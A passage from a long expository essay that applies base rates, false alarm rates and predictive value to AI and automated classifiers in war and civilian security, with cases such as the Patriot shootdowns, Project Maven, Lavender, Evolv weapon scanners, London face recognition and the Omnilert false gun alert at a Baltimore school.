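A false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is a demanding standard, but with a hit rate of 90 percent and a base rate of 0.1 percent, it would make nine in ten alarms genuine. A checkpoint with 500 harmless vehicles a day could record the required 30,000 encounters in 60 days, as long as nobody acted on the classifier's alarms during that time. A single false alarm would raise the requirement to about 47,000 encounters. The classifier in the running example would fail, since it would raise about 540 false alarms in 30,000 encounters.

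The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent and typical of those to come. Thirty thousand video frames of the same 50 cars would not count as 30,000 independent encounters. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, written for US military evaluators, explain that a larger test set reduces random error, but only a more varied one removes the bias caused by narrow data. Tests over two months of dry days would give little evidence of performance in rain. If commanders wanted the same assurance separately for day and night, and for wet and dry roads, they would need 30,000 encounters in each of the four combinations.

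The main limit on measuring a classifier's hit rate is the scarcity of real attacks. Detecting 29 out of 29 attacks would support a hit rate above 90 percent, but at the rate in the leaked Afghan reports, that many attacks would take about 25 years to occur. Evaluators can stage mock attacks instead, but the result holds only for attackers who behave like the people playing them. If real attackers learn which cues the classifier uses and change their behaviour, the evidence from those trials no longer applies.

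## Records from military systems in use

Combat provides the real attacks that test ranges lack, but armed forces seldom publish how often their classifiers were right. Most of what outsiders know comes from official inquiries, leaks, interviews and groups that count civilian deaths. A US air defence system that shot down friendly aircraft is the best documented, because air forces log their own flights and governments investigate the deaths of their own crews.

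### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them largely by how they fly, and can launch missiles automatically or with a crew's approval. The US Army had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which many of the objects on the screen are hostile and crews have no time to study each one. The Army trained crews to react quickly and trust the software.

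The invasion of Iraq was a very different setting. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that more than 60 Patriot fire units took part in the war. They engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, and the Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

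On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot. Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it without hurting anyone.

Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, a lower false alarm rate than the strictest one in the table of test sizes above. But the Patriots engaged only 11 targets, and two of them (18 percent) were friendly aircraft. At the same false alarm rate, battles with 500 enemy missiles and 500 friendly flights each would produce about one wrongful engagement every 40 battles. The true rate was probably higher than one in 20,000, because many sorties never came within range of a Patriot. The count also leaves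 out any aircraft that the software misclassified but the crew did not fire on.

Factors other than the low base rate also contributed. A British board of inquiry found in 2004 that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for such missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, although the threat in Iraq was much narrower. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the Patriot's radio query with a friendly code, had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of the codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

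The crew therefore saw what looked like a missile diving towards them and had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and taught them too little about the threats in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

The Defense Science Board reported that identification equipment performed poorly throughout the war. Nearly every flight was friendly, so even rare failures would have made a missing reply weak evidence of a threat. If the equipment had failed on just 1 percent of sorties, 410 friendly flights would have given no reply, compared with nine enemy missiles.

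Less is publicly known about the Hornet incident. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot crew saw a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, without realising that the system was in automatic mode, and it fired. If this account is right, the officer believed that the crew still had to decide whether to fire.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, sharing more data between air defence units, and giving Patriot operators more control through new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the follow-up, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army paid much more attention to the technical fixes than to the crews' expertise. More human control suits a sky full of friendly aircraft, but it could let missiles through in a heavy attack, which is what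 the Army first prepared the system for.

### Project Maven on unfamiliar ground

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, which it was recording faster than analysts could watch. Palantir's Maven Smart System came later. Much of the public evidence comes from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson and her book *Project Maven* (2026). In a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) raises the possibility that project leaders sometimes gave Manson a curated view. But many of the results they shared were unflattering, which makes those results easier to believe.

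Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes one of the first trials, at an undisclosed location in the Middle East that December. In the first few days, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. Just over a week later, after six updates, it was correct about 80 percent of the time. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, explained that the area might differ from the training videos, with more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. The share of errors halved, which is good evidence that updates in the field help. But both figures come from one location, so the improvement may not have carried over to the next.

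In the same month, the team installed Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software classified each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off and distracted the operators. It also marked far too many things. The operators disconnected it and tried it again only after a specialist came to work alongside them. Later, during a live raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen.

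Kraus recounts that even after that success, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* puts accuracy at around 50 percent when special operations units first used the software, and says it had difficulty telling men, women and children apart. It would have been little help to an analyst who needed to know whether a group of people might be fighters.

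The cause of the poor results in Somalia is uncertain because accounts of the training data conflict. Government Executive reports that the team trained the algorithms on video from the Middle East. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) writes that the first training footage came from Somalia. If Shabibi is right, the software did badly in a country it had been trained on footage from, so a change of setting can't explain most of its errors.

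Later moves provide stronger evidence of cue shift. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China about a similar drop in Ukraine, where the algorithms struggled with snow and could not tell working tanks from those with their turrets blown off.

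| Setting | Reported success of Maven's algorithms |
|---|---|
| Middle East, first days of the December 2017 trial | about 60% |
| Same trial, just over a week later | about 80% |
| Somalia, early use | under 50% of detections |
| Afghanistan | 70% |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, early in the 2022 invasion | 10 to 30% |

These figures are not fully comparable, because "success" may mean the share of objects found for one figure and the share of correct labels for another. The team also had no baseline for human analysts, who might have found the jungle and the snow difficult too. Still, the drops are large and match Shaya's findings from radar images of vehicles.

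In Ukraine, the US military collected new satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had its contractors retrain the algorithms. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes officers calling Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms overnight. Detection scores began to recover, but this took time in the opening phase of the war, when Ukraine needed targets most.

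The system also produced many false alarms after retraining. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would give analysts about 10,000 false detections to dismiss. The Americans passed Ukraine at most 267 targets in a day with Maven's help, so people must have done a lot of sorting if they searched areas that large.

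Manson told Hendrix that the Pentagon chose Somalia for the team's trials of the software partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". That judgment concerns the consequences for the Pentagon, since a wrongful strike harms a Somali family as much as any other.

### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, a van carrying three men drove through the village. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the men and blew off the right arm of the third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat.

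Barakat told NPR (2023) that his friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The dead men's relatives told NPR (2020) that the two were cousins who ran a van service and were not fighters. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, maintained that the van had "displayed hostile intent".

The Pentagon based its case mainly on the van's response to a warning. After other people had fired on US troops, the van passed through the same spot and headed towards soldiers farther down the road. An aircraft fired warning shots about 50 feet in front of it, and attacked when it kept going. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) found that the driver had hardly any time to respond. At 30 miles per hour, a van covers 50 feet in just over a second, so even a harmless driver would almost certainly have kept going.

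The military also interpreted explosions after the strike as a sign of weapons in the van. Common Dreams calls this untrue and compares it with a similar false claim after an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives.

If Shabibi's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. If the men were civilians, the error was the human judgment that the vehicle was a threat. Better detection can still lead to more wrongful deaths when it brings more people to the attention of soldiers who have poor evidence about them. Maven may not have changed the outcome here, because soldiers might have noticed the van themselves as it approached.

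The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After NPR's investigation it opened a second review, but it never released the results.

### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

In November 2026, Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven reached Somalia with those for the two years after. Airwars counts alleged US strikes and records a minimum number of civilian deaths for each. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the totals, from which the deaths per strike follow:

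| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

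The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence by itself. The share went from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If the risk per strike had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time. Changes in how thoroughly local people and journalists reported deaths could also affect the comparison.

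A bigger difficulty is that the campaign changed in early 2017, when President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The new policy loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Intercept's *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks* (2019) explains that the military could now attack anyone it deemed a member of the militant group al-Shabab, with less vetting by other agencies. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

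In signal detection terms, the government had lowered the threshold for a strike and widened the class of people it counted as threats. Both changes would likely increase strikes and civilian deaths even without new software. Strikes had already surged in April 2017 (SpaceWar, 2019), eight months before Maven arrived. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than three times the previous year's total.

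The timing makes the before-and-after comparison hard to interpret. The "before" period includes about eight months under the looser rules, so the later increase would understate the policy's full effect. Operators also disconnected Maven, so some strikes in the "after" period probably had no help from it. Comparing April to December 2017 with 2018 would keep the main rules the same, but it would still require a record of which strikes used the software.

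Maven could have contributed to the additional deaths. One of its purposes was to find more targets faster, and about two-thirds of those deaths came from the greater number of strikes. But looser rules would also increase the number of strikes, so the totals don't show how much each cause contributed. Shabibi acknowledges the other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

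His finding that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is better supported. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures. Supporters can point to individual cases. Just before one US drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than one second. This shows how software could save a life, but nobody has published figures on how often it has done so.

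Inside Story objects to treating policy and software as separate explanations, because people choose both a weapon's settings and the rules for its use. This is a reasonable view of responsibility, but whether to change the rules or the algorithm still matters for preventing more deaths.

### Lavender and the widening definition of a target

The errors reported for Lavender concern who counts as a threat, which is harder to determine than whether a picture shows a person or vehicle. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a machine learning system that gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000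 people as suspected militants.

According to the officers, the army authorised sweeping use of these lists about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023. Before that, staff had manually checked several hundred of the people Lavender flagged and concluded that it was right about 90 percent of the time. This figure is a predictive value because the sample included only flagged people, so it does not measure how many militants Lavender missed.

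If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. That would be about 0.17 percent of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so a very low false alarm rate could still put thousands of people in danger. With a sample of 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent.

The choice of whom to label as a militant in the training data matters more. An officer who had worked with Lavender's developers told Abraham that they included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, although he did not consider them militants. A civil defence worker might phone the same people as these employees, so the system could learn to treat an ordinary job as a sign of being a militant.

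If 3,000 of the people counted as correct were police or civil defence workers with no military role, counting them as errors would raise the error rate from 10 to 18 percent, even though Lavender's list stayed the same. Widening the definition of a target lowers the error rate by reclassifying some false alarms as hits. It also raises the base rate, with no improvement in the evidence.

The officers also said that the threshold moved with the demand for targets, and that on days when too few people scored above the usual level, they attacked people with lower scores. These people would normally be less likely to be militants than those already on the list, so a check made at the old threshold would overstate the accuracy of the new names. If 5,000 more people were marked and half of them were harmless, the error rate would be 50 percent for the new names, but the rate for the whole list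 would rise only from 10 to about 15 percent.

Some cues also became less reliable during the war. Lavender relied partly on phone data, and people fleeing their homes changed or shared phones. The system could mark someone who had the same name as a militant or had received a militant's old phone. Officers reported spending as little as 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. This check could not reveal that a militant's phone had passed to another man, such as his brother.

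The army had also changed how much harm to civilians it would accept. Officers told Abraham that before the war it had used this kind of strike on a person's home only against senior commanders. In the first weeks of the war, it permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under this policy, even a correct classification could lead to many civilian deaths.

The Israeli army denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts independently checked every target against the law and the army's own rules. Several officers gave detailed accounts, but the army has published neither the accuracy check nor the list. The 90 percent figure is therefore best treated as a serious allegation about the army's own estimate, not as a measurement of the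 system's accuracy.

### The school at Minab

In the strike on the Minab school, by contrast, the main error seems to have been in a record that was once correct. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that between 2013 and 2016, Iranians fenced the building off from the naval base, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, relied on that label.

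The cues had therefore changed long before the attack, but the officers reportedly didn't check the label against current evidence. The school was visible in satellite images, and its online presence went back years.

According to Semafor's military sources, people normally review targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has confirmed whether they asked for a comparison in this case. The software helps only after a person becomes suspicious, and reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect a problem. Running the comparison on every site would make the second check more independent of the first.

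Even rare errors in target records are dangerous when there are many targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, according to the Arms Control Association. If one record in 1,000 was badly out of date, about 13 of those strikes would have hit the wrong kind of place.

Sources disagree about whether AI contributed. Semafor's sources blame human analysts and say software would probably not have made the same mistake. US officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. But the Arms Control Association's summary of Central Command's preliminary assessment mentions an AI-generated target list with inadequate human supervision. These accounts could all be true if people created the wrong label and software then copied it into a list. Just Security suggests that investigators examine whether such a tool could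 have given an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how researchers identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. Five months after the attack, the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility, and its findings remain unpublished. The outdated record is still the best-supported explanation for the strike, but the evidence for it comes from leaks from an unfinished inquiry.

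### Drones in Ukraine that recognise targets

The war in Ukraine has produced many drones with some ability to recognise targets, but they differ in how much of the targeting they automate. In the more common kind, a pilot picks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone pointed at it if jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot classifies the threat, and the software only follows the chosen object.

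Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. These figures measure how often drones reach a target after someone has chosen it, so a drone that hit an ambulance its pilot had mistaken for a military truck would count as a success.

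Other drones can search for targets themselves. In October 2023, New Scientist reported that the Scout drone, made by the Ukrainian company Saker, could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had carried out a small number of attacks without a human operator. The claim came from the developers, and no public record lists what the drones attacked or how often they misidentified targets.

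A drone that can recognise a type of vehicle may also be unable to tell whose it is. Ukraine and Russia both use tanks of Soviet design, so a drone that identifies every T-72 correctly may still attack its own side. If the two armies' tanks look the same to the software, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance that a tank is Russian is the share of Russian tanks in the area. A Ukrainian commander may accept this risk where 99 in 100 tanks are Russian. If a Ukrainian advance reduced the share to 60 in 100, 40 percent of the tanks the drone attacked would be friendly.

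A commander can reduce this danger by limiting where and when the drone searches, but must update the limits as the front moves. Manson describes a similar idea for a war with China, in which US forces might give civilian ships time to leave a section of sea and then treat everything in it as hostile. Classification would then depend largely on location, and a fishing boat that had not heard the warning would look like a legitimate target.

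US attempts have had mixed results. Manson reports that the CIA took early versions of two autonomous weapons, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an explosive jet ski called Whiplash, to the region to test them. She told Bateman that automatic target recognition has not worked well on such systems. The Pentagon showed its top general that Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but sea spray on a boat's only camera could make the software lose track of a ship.

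### How secrecy distorts the record

Classifier errors in war usually become public only when someone investigates. Manson's book revealed Maven's part in the Barisha strike about seven years after it happened. Maven has long been exempt from freedom of information requests, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The US military may not always know whether it used AI in a particular strike. In February 2024, US airstrikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* quotes a US official who had told reporters, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When journalists asked about the software's role, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes,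 according to Airwars (2026).

Official counts of errors can also change under pressure. After a strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018, the US military announced that it had killed five militants and no civilians. A year later, following questions from Amnesty International and Congress, it admitted that two of the dead were civilians and blamed a "reporting error". More than five years after the strike, The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation into the deaths of a woman and a child, in what appears to be the same case. In the first half of 2019, the US command for Africa tracked seven reports of attacks in Somalia that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The Intercept (2020) found that the command acknowledged no civilian casualties there for the whole year.

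Because of these gaps, outsiders don't hear about wrongful strikes in places that no journalist can reach, or about most of the civilians whom an analyst or a program recognised in time. As with the checkpoint records, nobody can calculate a false alarm rate without a count of the harmless cases.

Some of the missing information may already exist. Supporters told Manson that systems like Maven could make the military more accountable, because they tag every piece of data and let investigators trace each step. Investigators could use such records to learn what the software showed before a strike and whether an operator accepted it. To learn whether the person in the picture was a threat, someone would still have to find out who had been killed.

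## Records from weapon detectors and other civilian security systems

Civilian security systems leave a fuller record than armed forces do of whether alarms were correct. When a scanner at a school or station raises an alarm, a guard usually searches the person at once and learns whether the alarm was right, so anyone with the counts can work out the predictive value. The hit rate, or share of weapons detected, remains mostly unknown because guards don't search the people the scanner lets through.

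The base rate of threats also changes more when a system moves from a battlefield to civilian screening than when it moves between battlefields. On the busy war-zone road in the earlier example, one vehicle in ten is a threat. At a station entrance, perhaps one person in many thousands carries a gun, and few of those intend to use it. A false alarm there normally leads to a search rather than a shot, which can justify a much lower threshold for raising an alarm, as long as the response stops at a search.

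### One scanner for stadiums, hospitals and schools

The Massachusetts company Evolv sells a walk-through scanner called Express, which people can pass through without emptying their pockets. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, lists stadiums, casinos, hospitals, houses of worship and schools among the places where Evolv markets the scanner.

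Harmless people carry different things in each of these places. The scanner reacts only to metal, according to a government complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF, so a laptop or a steel water bottle can set it off. Few people take a laptop to a football match, but many pupils bring one to school every day. If a scanner wrongly stopped a random 4 percent of pupils each day, each pupil would average about seven needless searches in a 180-day school year. The errors are unlikely to be random, though, because the same laptops pass the same scanner every morning, so guards could search some pupils daily and others never.

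Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. The scanners found five knives and repeatedly flagged laptops and other harmless devices, according to NBC Chicago. That is about $500,000 per knife, although the calculation doesn't include any weapons that pupils left at home because of the scanners.

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of falsely advertising that its Express scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

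The FTC doesn't say in its summary what the 50 percent is a share of. It presumably means that the scanner flagged about half of the harmless pupils, because having only half of all alarms be false would have been an excellent result for a school. Ferguson's account fits this reading, since he writes that false positives at the higher settings greatly reduced the promised advantages over metal detectors.

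Evolv introduced a more sensitive scanner setting in 2023 to catch more knives, but it told schools that the scanner would still miss some, raise more false alarms and perhaps need more staff. The setting moved the scanner along its ROC curve, trading fewer missed knives for more false alarms, without making it better at distinguishing weapons from harmless items. Evolv also suggested conveyor belts for diverting harmless items by hand, which brings back some of the work the scanner was supposed to save.

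Evolv advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as fully independent. According to Ferguson, the complaint also alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and had worked with the centre to remove negative findings. The centre specialises in sports venues, so schools might have learned little about how the scanner handles laptops even from an independent test.

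Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order that the FTC (2024) submitted to a federal court required the company to stop making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, the company says the agency challenged its past marketing, not the core efficacy of its products. The case was about advertising, but the complaint also alleged that the products detected guns and knives unreliably at average settings, and no court ruled on that allegation.

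### The New York subway pilot

New York City had already installed Evolv scanners at a city-run hospital when it tried them at subway stations in the summer of 2024. Mayor Eric Adams predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect whether someone was carrying a gun, CBS News reported. The police released the results two months after the pilot ended, following repeated requests from City & State (2024). Officers carried out 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days. The scans detected 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false positives.

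If an alarm led officers to each knife, 12 of the scanners' 130 alarms were right. The predictive value was therefore about 9 percent for weapons of any kind and zero for guns. The police reported a false positive rate of 4.29 percent, which is the share of all scans that ended in a false alarm. A reader could easily mistake this for the share of alarms that were false, which was about 91 percent.

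Even the 9 percent figure may overstate the share of real threats. Diane Akerman, an attorney at the Legal Aid Society, pointed out to CBS that the police had mentioned 12 knives but no arrests, according to Futurism. Some of the knives may have been ordinary pocket knives whose owners meant no harm.

The Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure", while Adams had called it "very impressive" before the police released any figures. Finding no guns doesn't show that the scanners can't detect them. The pilot averaged only about 91 scans a day, according to ArcaMax. If one rider in 1,000 had carried a gun, there would still have been about a 6 percent chance that officers scanned none of those riders during the pilot. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police statement omitted how long each screening took, how many officers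 were needed and how many riders refused.

The false alarm rate is more informative because it is based on more than 2,700 harmless riders. Millions of people use the subway each day, and violent crime there is rare, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). At the pilot's rate, every million scans would produce about 43,000 false alarms. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun and the scanner detected 90 percent of those guns, officers would find a gun in about one of every 480 alarms. Evolv's chief executive at the time had said the subway was not a good use for the scanners, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*.

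### Face recognition against watchlists

Most of an alarm system's alarms can be correct even when its targets are rare. In live face recognition, police cameras film people in the street, and software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watchlist. When a similarity score exceeds the threshold, an officer receives an alert, compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

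London's Metropolitan Police reported in September 2025 that its cameras had scanned about 3.1 million faces over the previous year and produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of which were false.

| | New York scanners, 2024 | London face recognition, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| People or faces scanned | 2,749 | about 3.1 million |
| Correct alarms | 12 (knives) | 2,067 |
| False alarms | 118 | 10 |
| Correct alarms as a share of scans | 1 in 230 | 1 in 1,500 |
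| False alarm rate | 1 in 23 | about 1 in 315,000 |
| Predictive value | 9% | 99.5% |

Correct alarms were rarer in London, but the predictive value was far higher because the false alarm rate was more than 10,000 times lower. A face reveals much more about who someone is than a metal object does about what they intend. But the London figure measures only whether the software named the right person. The deployments led to 962 arrests, fewer than half the number of correct alarms. Police may put someone on a watchlist just to check that they are obeying a court order, so a correctly identified person isn't always a threat.

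Both the threshold and the size of the watchlist affect the number of errors. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the face recognition software used in London. At a threshold of 0.6, about one passer-by in 6,000 set off a false alert when the watchlist had 10,000 faces, compared with about one in 60,000 when it had 1,000. Each added face is another chance of an accidental resemblance, so a police force that moves the same cameras to a new town and uses a list ten times as long can expect about ten times as many false alerts, even at the same threshold.

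The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but at lower thresholds Black people set off more false alerts. The Metropolitan Police has used a stricter threshold of 0.64, yet eight of the 10 people in its false alerts were Black. The sample is small, and the result depends on who walked past the cameras. But if 40 percent of those people had been Black, chance alone would have produced eight or more out of 10 in only about one year in 80.

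Earlier results were much worse. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police received 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were false, a predictive value of 7 percent. The force blamed poor-quality watchlist pictures. The software also improved in the following years, so the gap between Cardiff and London doesn't measure the effect of place alone.

Shops have had similar trouble with poor pictures. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition until 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. In 2023, federal regulators alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in shops in Black and Asian communities. One watchlist picture led to more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 shops across the United States. Nobody could have visited all those shops in that time, so the company could have recognised most of the alerts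 as errors without comparing any faces.

### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County, Maryland, has camera software that looks for visible guns. Its school system introduced the software, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, in 2023, and by the spring of 2024 had connected it to more than 7,000 existing cameras. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School while he and his friends waited for a lift home from football practice. The timeline below combines the official account in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* with details from Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

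| Time | What happened | What a false alarm costs at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 | The software flags an object in Allen's hand, and Omnilert's monitoring staff forward the alert | A reviewer's attention |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative look at the images and cancel the alert | Up to two minutes for three people |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the original alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | An armed police response |
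| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives | Guns pointed at teenagers, with a risk of shooting |

Officers handcuffed and searched Allen. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" he said afterwards in an interview relayed by KRDO. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage in which several officers look at the picture after the search and conclude that it looked more like a bag than a weapon.

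The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found the software had responded to Allen's hand movement, "including its position and angle", while he held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The investigation found that the bag itself had not set off the alert. Omnilert's spokesman instead mentioned the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. On either account, the cue is weak evidence of a gun in a school, where pupils often hold snacks and phones.

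Human review caught the error within two minutes, but not everyone who had received the alarm noticed the correction right away. Fifteen people, 10 of them from the police department, received the notification. Principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes" and are supposed to leave any decision to the safety office. Kenwood's principal opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that doing this on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message, and the principal noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds.

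The alert also became more convincing as it passed from person to person. By the time it reached the patrol officers, it was "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". A principal's report of a weapon would normally be far more credible than an unreviewed software alert. The officers may not have known that this report was based on an alert that three people had already rejected.

The police department said its officers had responded proportionally to the information they had. According to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*, the superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had worked as designed. That is a fair defence of the software, which only has to send doubtful images to a person. But a system that sends unconfirmed alerts to 15 phones also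 has to deliver the cancellation reliably.

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials on 17 November 2026. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) reports their allegation that the school system had "no standards or protocols" to protect them from false alerts. *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, proposes that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. Either step might have kept officers from drawing their guns.

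Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none because the software analyzes objects and does not consider race. Its errors could still be unequal, and ruling that out would require counts of false alarms for each group. The finding also doesn't address the grandfather's other question, whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

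### Screening in two stages

Tiered screening puts a sensitive test first and a more specific one second, as in the earlier air cargo example. Cazares explains that the first stage should only identify what needs a closer look, not declare a threat. Only about one in 950 of the items that the first cargo screener clears contains explosives, so the cleared items can go onto the plane without the second check.

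The two screeners' combined hit rate is 88 percent, lower than the first screener's 90 percent or the second's 98 percent, because a threat gets through if either screener clears it. The first screener needs a low threshold for flagging items, since the second cannot catch the threats it misses.

The same approach could reduce the number of searches in the subway. Suppose that 100 of a million riders carry guns, and that the scanner detects 90 percent of them at the pilot's false alarm rate. A second device, such as a bag X-ray, then flags 95 percent of the remaining armed riders and 1 percent of the harmless ones:

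| | Armed riders flagged | Harmless riders flagged | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 90 | 43,000 | 0.2% |
| Both stages, with independent errors | 86 | 430 | 17% |
| Both stages, if a tenth of the scanner's false alarms also fool the X-ray | 86 | 4,700 | 1.8% |

As at the imaginary checkpoint, a second check needs independent evidence. If even one false alarm in ten comes from an object that sets off both devices, perhaps a tool shaped like a gun, the second check loses most of its benefit. A similar problem arises when a reviewer looks at the same still image as the software. At Kenwood, Omnilert's monitoring staff forwarded the false alarm, but the school's safety staff rejected it after looking at the images.

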